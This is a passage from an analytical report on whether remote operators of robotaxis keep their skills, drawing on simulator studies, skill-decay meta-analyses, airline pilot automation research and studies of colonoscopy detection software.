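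The comparison with no memory task is less reliable because those trials always came first. Participants were a little faster with the easy version than without it, but they may still have been getting used to the workstation in the first trials. If so, people learn the routine steps of this job very quickly and would find them fairly easy to relearn.

A more serious limit for the question of skill is that the study hardly tests whether operators would notice a request that needed a different answer. The workstation named the problem and suggested what to do, such as "Give Clearance", participants had practised all three cases beforehand, and the puddle was always harmless. Self-ratings also cannot identify an operator who is confident and wrong. The experiment does show that people can carry out routine assistance under a moderate load. Schrank and colleagues acknowledge that the cases were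 few and routine, and leave complex and unfamiliar ones to later research.

### Comparing ways to help

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of guiding simulated vehicles through roadworks. The 23 participants chose from paths the system offered, placed waypoints, or drew a path with the mouse. They had two minutes to guide one to four vehicles at once.

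Choosing an offered path worked best. Participants rated its workload at about 6 on a 20-point scale, compared with 8 for waypoints and nearly 10 for drawing, and their vehicles stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Drawing led to the most missed requests, especially with four vehicles waiting. But the simulation always offered at least one suitable path. Colley and colleagues note that a real system might recommend a poor one and suggest keeping waypoints as a backup.

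This is a sensible design, but it affects how often operators practice placing waypoints. If offered paths are the default, operators will place waypoints, the harder tool, only when the software has no good path. Those cases should become less common as the software improves, and they would mainly be the more difficult ones.

The experiment left out remote driving and delay. No published experiment appears to have had the same operators solve the same cases once by assistance and once by remote driving, which would be the best test of how the two roles differ. Colley and colleagues describe two studies that come close. In one, a Swedish project, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events, two of them using a steering wheel and pedals. Participants complained that they lacked the information to control the trucks properly, including a full view of the surroundings,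 and didn't know when the automation could take over again.

In the other study, by Brecht and colleagues in 2024, eight industry experts evaluated methods ranging from direct control to waypoints. They favoured a mixture in which the operator sometimes steers with the system's help, sometimes plans with it, and sometimes corrects its perception of the scene. An operator who used all of these methods would have more skills to maintain than one who only gave advice, and less time to practise each.

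### How often would one person get practice?

The calculation below uses Waymo's February 2026 figures to give a rough, illustrative estimate for its remote assistants. It assumes that agents work 40 hours a week and share all requests evenly. The request rates are invented because Waymo publishes none.

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, or roughly 13,600 miles per person. If vehicles send a request every 100 miles, each person receives about 136 requests a week.

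| The case arises once every | Cases a week in the whole fleet | Average gap for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 40,000 | 18 minutes of work |
| 100,000 miles | 40 | 7 weeks |
| 1,000,000 miles | 4 | 73 weeks |

Chance makes some agents' experience differ widely from these averages. If the rarest cases arrive at random, about 49% of agents (e^(−52/73)) would see none in a year, and about a quarter would see none in two years. Even for the case with an average gap of seven weeks, about one agent in six would see none in any given three months.

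On these assumptions, agents practise routine judgement constantly and some rare kinds hardly at all. Nobody outside Waymo knows which cases belong in which row. Requests involving a worker waving traffic through might come every day, while those involving a worker waving a car through a red light might come once in a million miles. An agent who reads hand signals every day would find the rare case partly familiar, but may have no recent practice at deciding whether the worker or the light takes priority. Whether a gap of seven weeks or a year does any harm depends on how fast people forget.

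The figure of 136 requests a week may also overstate how much practice an agent gets. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If that means nine in ten, the agent answers only about 14 a week. She may still have studied the scene for the others, but she didn't have to commit to an answer.

However, requests are not shared evenly, because Waymo sends the most complex cases to its Event Response Team. If 30 specialists took all the million-mile cases, each would handle one about every seven or eight weeks instead of every 73 weeks. The other agents would get no practice at them, which is fine as long as a specialist is always available.

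The estimate does not apply to remote driving. Waymo's agents had no on-road practice with the shoulder tool, no matter how many requests they answered, and it is unknown how much practice Tesla's operators get. Only a service like Vay's clearly gives people regular practice at remote driving.

### What better software does to the gaps

It is tempting to conclude that operators will get less practice as the vehicles improve, but this depends on staffing. The average gap in weeks for one agent is:

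number of agents ÷ (fleet miles per week × cases per mile)

Suppose the software improves until every kind of case is half as frequent. With 294 agents, the seven-week gap grows to about 15 weeks. It returns to seven weeks if the company also cuts the staff to 147, or if it keeps all 294 agents and doubles the miles its fleet drives. Better autonomy therefore lengthens the gaps only if the company doesn't cut staff or expand the fleet in proportion.

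A company has a financial reason to do one or the other. It probably can't cut staff in proportion, because it needs enough people on duty to answer quickly when many vehicles send requests at once. A small operator that must staff a control room all night for a few dozen cars would have the longest gaps.

Improvements are also unlikely to reduce every kind of case equally. Suppose the software starts handling half of the routine requests but none of the rare ones, and the company halves its staff. Each agent still gets 136 requests a week, but the rare case that used to come every seven weeks now comes in less than four. Her work is harder, and she gets more practice with rare cases. If the software instead starts handling most of the rare cases, the total workload barely changes, so the company has no reason to cut staff and each agent goes longer between the rare cases that remain.

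Motional's experience with stationary obstacles suggests that a common case can become uncommon within a few years. If the number of these cases per agent fell along with their share, long-serving agents could get worse at finding ways around obstacles, and newer agents might never have learned how.

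## What fades when a skill goes unused?

After a few months without practice, people usually retain continuous control skills, such as holding an aircraft steady, better than memorised series of steps. There is little evidence that this advantage lasts beyond a year. We can't conclude much about remote assistants from this, because researchers have hardly measured how long people keep the ability to judge an unfamiliar scene.

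### Four months away from the simulator

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer ran the best-known experiment on this question, which they reported in 1960 and published in a journal in 1971. They taught two groups to fly an aircraft simulator on instruments, that is, from the dials without looking outside, and tested them again four months later. For part of the task, the trainees had to correct the controls continuously to hold the aircraft where it should be. The rest was procedures, which required them to remember separate actions and do them in the right order.

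After the gap, the trainees had forgotten enough of the procedures to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft was measurably worse in some respects, but not by enough to matter operationally. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, adds that the loss was relatively large for emergency procedures, which pilots most need to remember without warning.

The amount of training also made a difference. The group that had ten training trials did better after the gap than the group that had five. It needed more trials to get back to its old standard, but only because that standard was higher, and it needed no more than the other group in proportion to its original training.

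Sitterley and Berge found a similar pattern in 1972, when they tested people on flying a space vehicle from launch to orbit and on emergency procedures. According to Gawron, people's control of the vehicle got only moderately worse in the first three months without practice, but their performance of the emergency procedures was much worse after one month and dropped sharply again at four.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, regulators used the 1971 research to guide their rules on how much recent experience pilots must have. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules, as long as they carry no passengers. The requirement is stricter for instrument flight, which demands more thinking.

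### Combining the early studies

One experiment can't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined results from 53 articles in which people learned a skill, stopped using it, and were tested again. Some of the original researchers counted errors and others timed people, so the team converted every result to a common measure, *d*, which is the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation (how much people's scores vary). If *d* is −1, the average person has dropped from the middle of the freshly trained group to about its 16th percentile.

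Arthur and colleagues report in their abstract 189 data points and a loss that grows from −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than a year. In their detailed results, which exclude 11 outliers, the loss doesn't grow steadily. The average was −1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, −0.65 for gaps of about one to three months, and −1.27 for gaps of more than a year. Only three data points had a gap of more than a year, while half of all the data points had a gap of a week or less. The studies also used different tasks, so the tasks with short gaps may have been easier to forget. The results support the general claim that people lose more over longer gaps, but they are too uneven to give a reliable curve.

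A *d* of −1.4 means that the average person would now rank at about the 8th percentile of the original group. It is not a percentage loss, although Arthur and colleagues misread it as one when they write that, after a year, the average participant was performing at less than 92% of the earlier level. If everyone in the original group had performed almost equally well, the actual drop could be small.

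The team then compared different kinds of tasks and tests, averaging over gaps of all lengths:

| Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks (−0.75) | Cognitive tasks (−1.15) |
| Tasks scored on speed (−0.32) | Tasks scored on accuracy (−1.00) |
| Discrete tasks, with a fixed sequence and an end (−0.71) | Continuous tasks (−1.04) |
| Natural tasks, such as typing (−0.93) | Artificial tasks, such as mazes (−0.98) |
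| Tests of recognition (−0.85) | Tests of recall (−0.96) |
| Retest in the same conditions as training (−0.94) | Retest in different conditions (−2.07) |

Physical tasks depend on strength, endurance or coordination. Cognitive tasks involve perceiving, calculating, solving problems or making decisions. The difference of 0.40 between them is the main statistical support for the idea that people retain physical skills better than cognitive ones.

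In the third row, people lost more skill on continuous tasks, which contradicts the flight experiment. Arthur and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair. Of the 120 data points for continuous tasks, 85 came from cognitive tasks and 108 from tasks scored on accuracy, and both types showed larger losses. Similar mixing could distort any row of the table, and the team had too few data points to separate the effects. The largest difference, between the same and different retest conditions, is particularly uncertain because only four data points involved different conditions.

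Arthur and colleagues also looked at overlearning, which is practice that continues after a person can do the task correctly. They found only a weak effect, though earlier reviewers had considered overlearning the most important protection against forgetting. This is poor evidence against overlearning, because 83% of the data points had no information about it and the rest covered a narrow range.

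### Motor skills over longer gaps

Much more research is now available, partly because medical schools have tested how well students and doctors retain practical skills. Tatel analysed it in his doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023). He and his adviser, Phillip Ackerman, then published a journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 results from 457 reports.

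"Procedural" means different things in these studies. In the flight experiments, a procedure is a series of steps to remember. Tatel uses "procedural skill" for any learned action that requires movement, including both keeping a pointer on a moving target and taking a rifle apart. He left out purely mental tasks, so his results show how people lose skills that involve movement, but not how that loss compares with the loss of mental skills.

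The table shows his estimates of the average loss, in standard deviations. The times for losing half of the training gains come from the 2025 paper, and the other figures come from the dissertation, which used nearly the same data.

| How researchers scored the skill | Extra loss per month | Loss at 6 months | Loss at 12 months | Half of gains lost after | All gains lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
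| Accuracy | 0.08 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 6.5 months | About 15 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 13 months | About 27 months |
| Both together | 0.06 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 11 months | About 30 months |

Training improved accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. The estimated loss reaches half of that gain, about 0.75 standard deviations, shortly after six months.

These figures are averages over very different tasks, so they don't reliably predict when a particular skill will fade. The length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy, 5% for speed and 15% for the combined scores. The estimates for long gaps also rest on little data, since nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

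Tatel also assumed that people lose skill at a steady rate. The line fitted to the accuracy data starts with a loss of 0.25 when no time has passed, so the real loss is probably faster at first and slower later. He tried curves, which fitted the accuracy data better, but rejected them because they implied that people sometimes get better while not practising.

To compare his results with the older ones, Tatel repeated the analysis by Arthur and colleagues using only motor skills, from studies published up to 1998. For gaps of up to a week, the loss of accuracy was 0.13, compared with about 1 in the original analysis. For gaps of six months to a year, it was 1.12, compared with 1.03. Beyond a year it was 2.51, compared with 1.27, though these two figures rest on seven and three data points respectively. Motor skills therefore held up much better over the first week but showed no sign of holding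 up better over a year.

The difference between continuous and discrete tasks is also less clear in the newer research. People retained continuous tasks better when researchers scored speed and accuracy together, but when they scored accuracy alone, performance on the two kinds of task declined at almost the same rate.

People lost accuracy in real-world skills more slowly than in laboratory ones, by 0.11 standard deviations a month, whereas the older analysis had found almost no difference. They also tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. Because the real-world tasks were more complex, Tatel couldn't tell whether the complexity or the real-world setting mattered. He found no convincing difference between medical, sporting, and military or transport skills.

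Accuracy also declined more slowly, by 0.06 standard deviations a month, when people had occasional chances to practise during the gap. This finding comes from comparing different studies, not from an experiment that gave only some people practice. It is still encouraging for remote operators, who may occasionally meet a rare case.

### Why steering may outlast a checklist

Tatel describes two long-standing explanations for forgetting. The memory of a movement may weaken when a person doesn't use it, or something the person has learned since may interfere with it. Neither explains why control should last longer than a list of steps, so researchers have also looked at how people practise each.

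A person holding an aircraft level makes many small corrections on every flight, but may go through an emergency procedure only once. An hour of training therefore includes far more repetitions of control than of emergency procedures, and is more likely to take the trainee past basic competence into overlearning in control.

Controlling an aircraft also gives the pilot constant feedback. The dials show when it drifts, so the pilot can correct a slightly rusty movement before it does any harm. But a pilot who forgets the fourth step of a procedure may notice nothing unusual until much later. The third step doesn't necessarily remind him of the fourth, and he has even fewer reminders of a rule he rarely needs. Similarly, Arthur and colleagues say that people remember more when the test resembles the conditions in which they learned, because the surroundings help them recall what to do.

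Some of the advantage of continuous skills may come from the way researchers measure them. Arthur and colleagues note that tests of fixed sequences may pick up smaller mistakes than tests of continuous control. Tatel adds that a continuous task lets people practise during the retest. After two minutes of following a moving target, a person may have recovered much of the skill he had lost, and his average score will not show how badly he started.

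These explanations suggest that skill at remote driving could fade faster than skill at ordinary driving. Delayed feedback makes a rusty movement harder to correct, and the habits of everyday driving may interfere. In a 1964 experiment that Gawron reviews, Melton had 336 students follow a target with either normal or reversed controls. Over gaps of up to a week, the students lost more of their skill with the reversed controls. Delayed feedback and reversed controls are different problems, but both require people to suppress a familiar habit.

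### Getting a skill back

People can often quickly recover a skill that seems lost. In the early 1900s, the psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, then retrained over 11 days. Another early researcher practised typing daily for five months and tested himself 25 years later and again 50 years later, when he was over 80. Tatel concludes from these and similar studies that people could rarely match their old performance at first, but needed less time to regain the skill than to learn it.

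Later studies with more participants had similar results. Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed the field in 1972 and found that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the trials they had originally needed. In Sitterley and Berge's spaceflight study, participants were proficient again after five practice runs. Gawron also cites a 1971 study in which rusty commercial pilots regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

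A remote driver who can practise first has much less of a problem than one who has to drive immediately. A driver called to move a car stranded across a junction may relearn how to allow for the connection delay within a few minutes, but she has to do so in real traffic. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient survives.

Many studies underestimate this initial loss because they average over several attempts. In his data, 378 of 1,352 results showed people performing better after the gap than before it, and 122 of these came from gaps longer than a week. Relearning during the test probably explains some of these improvements. Others may reflect unreported practice, or people trading off speed against accuracy. If a remote driver returned after six months and steered as accurately as before but at half the speed, a test that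 counted only her errors would record no loss.

### How far the pattern applies to remote operators

Studies of working pilots suggest that how well a skill lasts depends on more than whether it is physical or mental. In 1973, Hollister and colleagues gave private and commercial pilots three test flights. The pilots scored highest on preflight checks and take-off, which they did most often, and lowest on things they rarely practised, such as stalls and flying on instruments. This research is popularly summarised as showing that physical skills last and mental ones fade, but that would predict something closer to the opposite, because a preflight check is a fixed series of steps, while handling a stall takes a good deal of control. The study doesn't measure decay directly, because the pilots may always have been worse at stalls, but its results fit the view that recent practice matters more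 than whether a task is physical or mental.

Many tasks also require people to control a vehicle and take in information at the same time. Caines and Danoff compared 176 military pilots in 1967, some with regular flying duties and others who flew only to stay proficient. The second group had more deficiencies, mostly in tasks that required taking in information quickly while controlling the aircraft. Similarly, a remote driver who can still steer well on an empty road might struggle at a busy junction, where she has to steer while watching a cyclist and an approaching bus.

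The saying is even less useful for remote assistants, because the "mind" part in the flight experiments was memory for procedures, while most of an assistant's work is looking at a street and deciding what is going on. Assistants do need some memory for procedures, for example to know what to do after a collision or which rule takes priority when a worker waves a car through a red light. The flight results suggest that they could forget some of this within months if they rarely use it.

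The cognitive tasks in the 1998 analysis don't fill this gap. They were varied, and 85 of the 109 data points came from continuous tasks, so they weren't mainly memorised checklists. But Arthur and colleagues write that they did not focus on perceptual skills, such as telling similar things apart, and they suggest that later researchers test whether people lose these at a different rate. Tatel's analysis excludes tasks without movement, including visual search. Neither analysis shows whether an assistant who reads streets all day keeps her perceptual skills through constant practice or slowly loses the ones she needs only for unusual scenes.

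For remote drivers, the main uncertainty is how well they learned the skill. Gardlin and Sitterley concluded that people's skill level at the end of training best predicts how much they retain. In a study of simulated space missions, people with 60 training trials lost twice as much as people with 120. But when Ammons and colleagues gave students one hour or eight hours of practice at following a target, the groups performed equally well two years later. Extra training seems to protect a skill for a time, but it may not replace later practice.

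Experienced motorists have overlearned ordinary steering and will probably keep it through a long break, but few people have overlearned steering through a delayed video link. Someone who drives cars remotely every day for a company like Vay may overlearn it, but a Tesla operator who takes a short course and then mostly gives advice probably won't. If Tatel's average for accuracy applied to her, and her first real case came six months after the course, she would have lost nearly half of what she gained in training. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since his data came mostly from laboratory, medical and sporting tasks, and he reports no separate estimate for remote driving.

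## What fades when people supervise a machine that does the work?

Airline pilots who have spent years supervising automatic systems can usually still control an aircraft by hand, but many make mistakes when they have to navigate or deal with a faulty instrument without the computer's help. In one medical study, doctors who had started using detection software found fewer growths unaided than they had before, but another study found no such decline. These pilots and doctors kept doing their jobs while a machine did part of the work, so their position is closer to a remote operator's than that of the trainees who spent four months away from the simulator.

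### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a NASA simulator of the Boeing 747-400. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. About three-quarters of their total hours were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next leg by itself. A second pilot working with the researchers sat beside each participant and did routine tasks on request, but didn't offer advice or point out mistakes.

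The first test measured how well the pilots controlled the plane. They flew with the autopilot on, then by hand while following a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They also flew using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error if a pilot was more than 10 knots off the assigned speed or 300 feet off the assigned altitude, or if the course needle reached the end of its scale.

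Most of the flying was good enough. On the approach to the runway with basic instruments, one of the 16 pilots strayed too far to the side of the correct path and two strayed too far above or below it. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The pilots had more trouble during the busy climb after abandoning a landing. With basic instruments they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director.

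A less expected result was that, on the way to the airport, pilots missed the most speed targets when they steered by hand while an automatic throttle managed the speed. They missed 11 of 48 this way, compared with 7 with basic instruments and 4 with the autopilot on. The differences could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues suspect that the throttle system works less well without the autopilot, or that pilots don't fully understand it. A remote driver who steers while cruise control holds the speed shares the work with the machine in a similar way.

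Next, the pilots had to navigate using radio beacons on the ground, without the flight management computer. This meant selecting a beacon, setting a course, noticing when the aircraft reached the beacon, and setting up the next leg. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment.

The pilots made their mistakes later. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then didn't descend to it. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error. Most of these mistakes were lapses in situation awareness, in which the pilots lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

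### Noticing a fault and dealing with it

The researchers then introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the warnings for them. They made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude, gave the pilot a false heading, and blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. In the first two cases, other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings, but in the third, every airspeed reading was wrong.

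| What the pilot did | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Identified the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

All 16 pilots noticed a problem with the altimeter, but 12 still left their assigned altitude. The 12 were all five pilots who had not checked another altimeter and seven of the 11 who had, so checking was not enough. Those seven may have checked too late or been slow to act on what they saw.

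The pilots also got into trouble with the false airspeed even when they knew what was wrong. At least 14 of them both identified the fault and came close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The control column shakes to warn that a stall is near. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had four to 13.

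The pilots were therefore much better at noticing that something was wrong than at following up on it. A remote assistant could have the same difficulty. Suppose she sees a cone in the video that is missing from the 3D picture of what the vehicle has detected. She may find this odd and still approve the vehicle's plan, because the lane looks clear and another request is waiting.

Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, it may do little to help pilots diagnose new ones.

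### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes during normal flight, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate by beacons.

Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Differences in mind wandering could therefore account for about 30% of the variation in errors. The link was even stronger in the airspeed failure, where unrelated thoughts across the whole session had a correlation of 0.76 with the number of stall warnings. But with only 16 pilots, these figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

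Casner and colleagues think pilots can keep their navigation skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they don't. Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015) describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods, even though automation is supposed to free them to think ahead.

A simpler possible explanation for the correlation is that some people are more easily distracted than others. They would make more errors in the simulator even if their skills were intact, like Carla, who clipped the kerb because a colleague spoke to her. The researchers measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so they could not tell whether the errors came from skills lost over years of inattention or from distraction that day.

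### How much of this was decay?

Nobody had tested these pilots when their skills were fresh, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Casner and colleagues therefore inferred decay from the pilots' present performance and their memories of their training. This inference is reasonable for navigation, because all 16 said they had received considerable training with beacons, and experienced 747 pilots could almost certainly follow a chart at one time. The inference is weaker for instrument failures, because three of the pilots did not report considerable training in them and the others may never have been good at handling them.

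The pilots had also practised some skills more recently than others. Eleven at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep in practice, but none practised navigating by beacon. Their manual control may have lasted better partly because they used it. Practice can't be the whole explanation, since only two pilots also practised with the flight director off, and most of the others still flew a good approach without it.

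The generous limits for errors could also have hidden some loss of control. A pilot whose altitude used to vary by 50 feet and now varies by 200 would still pass. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) studied how airline pilots' manual handling related to their recent flying experience. Casner and colleagues describe the result as "rustiness" with few errors serious enough to matter in operation, and say they saw much the same in their own pilots. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites Ebbatson's work and a later study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as suggesting that pilots who spend more time flying with automation perform worse when they fly without it.

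*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) also cites Ebbatson's study and a 2016 paper by Koglbauer as evidence that pilots with little recent hands-on flying lose some manual proficiency. Leonidov identified 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of a commercial jet. In 41 of them, the reports cited poor manual flying, wrong control inputs or slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing. Slow recognition is a failure of situation awareness, so the count doesn't show how often the crew's handling was at fault.

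The pilot studies are therefore compatible. Pilots' control gets less precise but usually stays within the limits that matter in an airliner. A remote driver has much smaller limits. An error of a few feet is trivial for an aircraft on its way to an airport, but it can put a car into a fence or the next lane, so skills that count as "mostly intact" in a pilot could easily be inadequate for a remote driver.

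### What happens when the hands keep working

Colonoscopy is a useful case because it separates perceptual skill from motor practice. The doctor guides a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software can analyze the same video and mark suspected growths. The doctor still handles the instrument, so if the doctor gets worse at finding adenomas without the software, a lack of motor practice is unlikely to be the reason.

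*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

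The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms. Budzyń and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to suggest that using AI might worsen an outcome that matters to patients.

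However, the patients and the workload changed at the same time as the software arrived. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the adjustments probably didn't remove all the differences between the patients, and that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without the software were chosen at random. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If busier doctors hurried, they could have missed more adenomas even if their skills hadn't changed.

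Some of the results also fit poorly with a general loss of skill. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women among the doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, a change small enough to be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest declines, which could happen if their early rates were high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

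The detection rate with the software on was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the software arrived. This difference could be due to chance. But if the software helps at all, the rate should have been higher, unless the doctors had become much less attentive or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas among later patients would also explain part of the unaided decline without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overestimated the software's benefit because the unaided doctors in those trials had already got worse.

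Even if the software did cause the decline, the doctors' skill had probably not decayed through lack of use. They were still doing nearly half of their examinations without the software, and only three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that over-reliance made the doctors less focused and motivated when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly when the software is off. This would be a change of habit, which she might be able to reverse quickly.

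### The replication that found no loss

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more.

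| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced doctors' rate looks higher at the end, but three doctors in that group with lower detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

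Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm may therefore disappear once people know they have to rely on themselves. But the Norwegian doctors also had time to recover during the last phase. Most did dozens or hundreds of unaided examinations, which the researchers combined into one rate. If a doctor missed more polyps in the first ten examinations after losing the software, the average would hardly show it.

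The trial could also have missed a smaller lasting effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a decline from 28% to roughly 23%. The trial also did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less careful search may miss first. It is good evidence against a large, permanent loss but provides little evidence about the first day doctors work unaided.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, also found no decline in doctors' unaided detection rate. The centre had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. Over three years, though, ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss.

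A letter about this study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas in the examinations without the software, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. This is possible, but the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' matching did not remove. A cancer is also harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so distraction by small growths is an incomplete explanation for such a large difference.

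*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published a month later, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy evidence therefore shows that people could get worse at searching a scene while their hands stay in practice, but not that they usually do.

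### From the cockpit to the control room

The hand-flying results are the least useful for predicting what will happen to remote assistants. The 747 pilots had thoroughly learned to fly by hand before they began relying on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to people with weaker initial training. A remote assistant who has never steered through a delayed video link has no remote-driving skill to retain. The results apply better to someone who drove cars remotely every day for years and then moved to an assistance job.

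The link between errors and wandering thoughts doesn't fit most remote assistants either. A pilot monitors the same aircraft for hours while little happens, but a Waymo agent spends only seconds on a case, so her mind has less time to drift. Her difficulty is that she must understand a situation she hasn't been watching. The pilots' results don't measure how well people do this, because the pilots had been on the flight from the beginning. The comparison with pilots better fits someone who watches a robotaxi continuously, ready to press a stop button, or an assistant who has sent a vehicle outside its operational design domain and must watch the whole manoeuvre.

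The pilots had trouble navigating because the computer worked out where they were and what came next, so they had stopped doing it themselves. A remote assistant who looks at a blocked street and chooses a path around the obstruction is still judging the scene herself. If skills fade because people don't use them, she should keep her ability to judge the common scenes she handles every day. She gets no practice at the scenes the ADS now handles alone, or at finding out why it stopped unless her job requires it.

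For that reason, the instrument failures are the part of the pilot study most relevant to diagnostic skill. Like a pilot with two altimeters that show different altitudes, an assistant may have two views of a street that don't match. She has to notice the difference, find out which view is wrong and change what she does. But a pilot who ignores a bad altimeter soon drifts off altitude and triggers an alert. If an assistant overlooks a dirty camera and the vehicle gets past the van safely, she gets no sign that she missed it.

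### When the assistant only confirms

The parallel with both studies is closer when the vehicle proposes an answer and the assistant approves it. Motional's vehicles send a plan with their request, and the experimental German workstation suggested actions to the operator. In both, the software has already interpreted the scene and chosen a manoeuvre, much as the flight computer had chosen the next leg.

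In their editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) argue that a surgical trainee could become very good at verifying an answer "without learning how to generate one". This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but it fits the task analysis of the yes/no prompt, which rarely requires a remote assistant to devise a plan. An assistant who has only approved plans for a year may be slow to come up with a path when a request arrives without a proposal.

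A remote assistant might not even practise verification properly. If 98 of every 100 proposals are good, an assistant who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time, and her record will look excellent. She practises recognising bad plans only if she examines each one, and she learns from the two bad ones only if someone tells her about them.

Robotaxis may give their remote assistants more reason to stay alert than the colonoscopy software gives doctors. The software marks growths throughout the examination, including obvious ones, whereas a vehicle requests help mainly when it is uncertain. Its proposals in those moments are probably worse than its ordinary driving decisions. But no robotaxi company publishes how often its assistants reject a proposal, so we can't tell whether bad ones are frequent enough to keep assistants alert.

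An assistant can approve a bad plan without having lost any skill. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish skill loss from complacency, a failure to check what the automation is doing. Only skill loss remains when the automation is removed. To tell them apart, a company would have to give assistants some cases without a proposed plan and compare their answers, especially the first few, with those they gave when they were new. No company or researcher appears to have published such a test for remote assistants.

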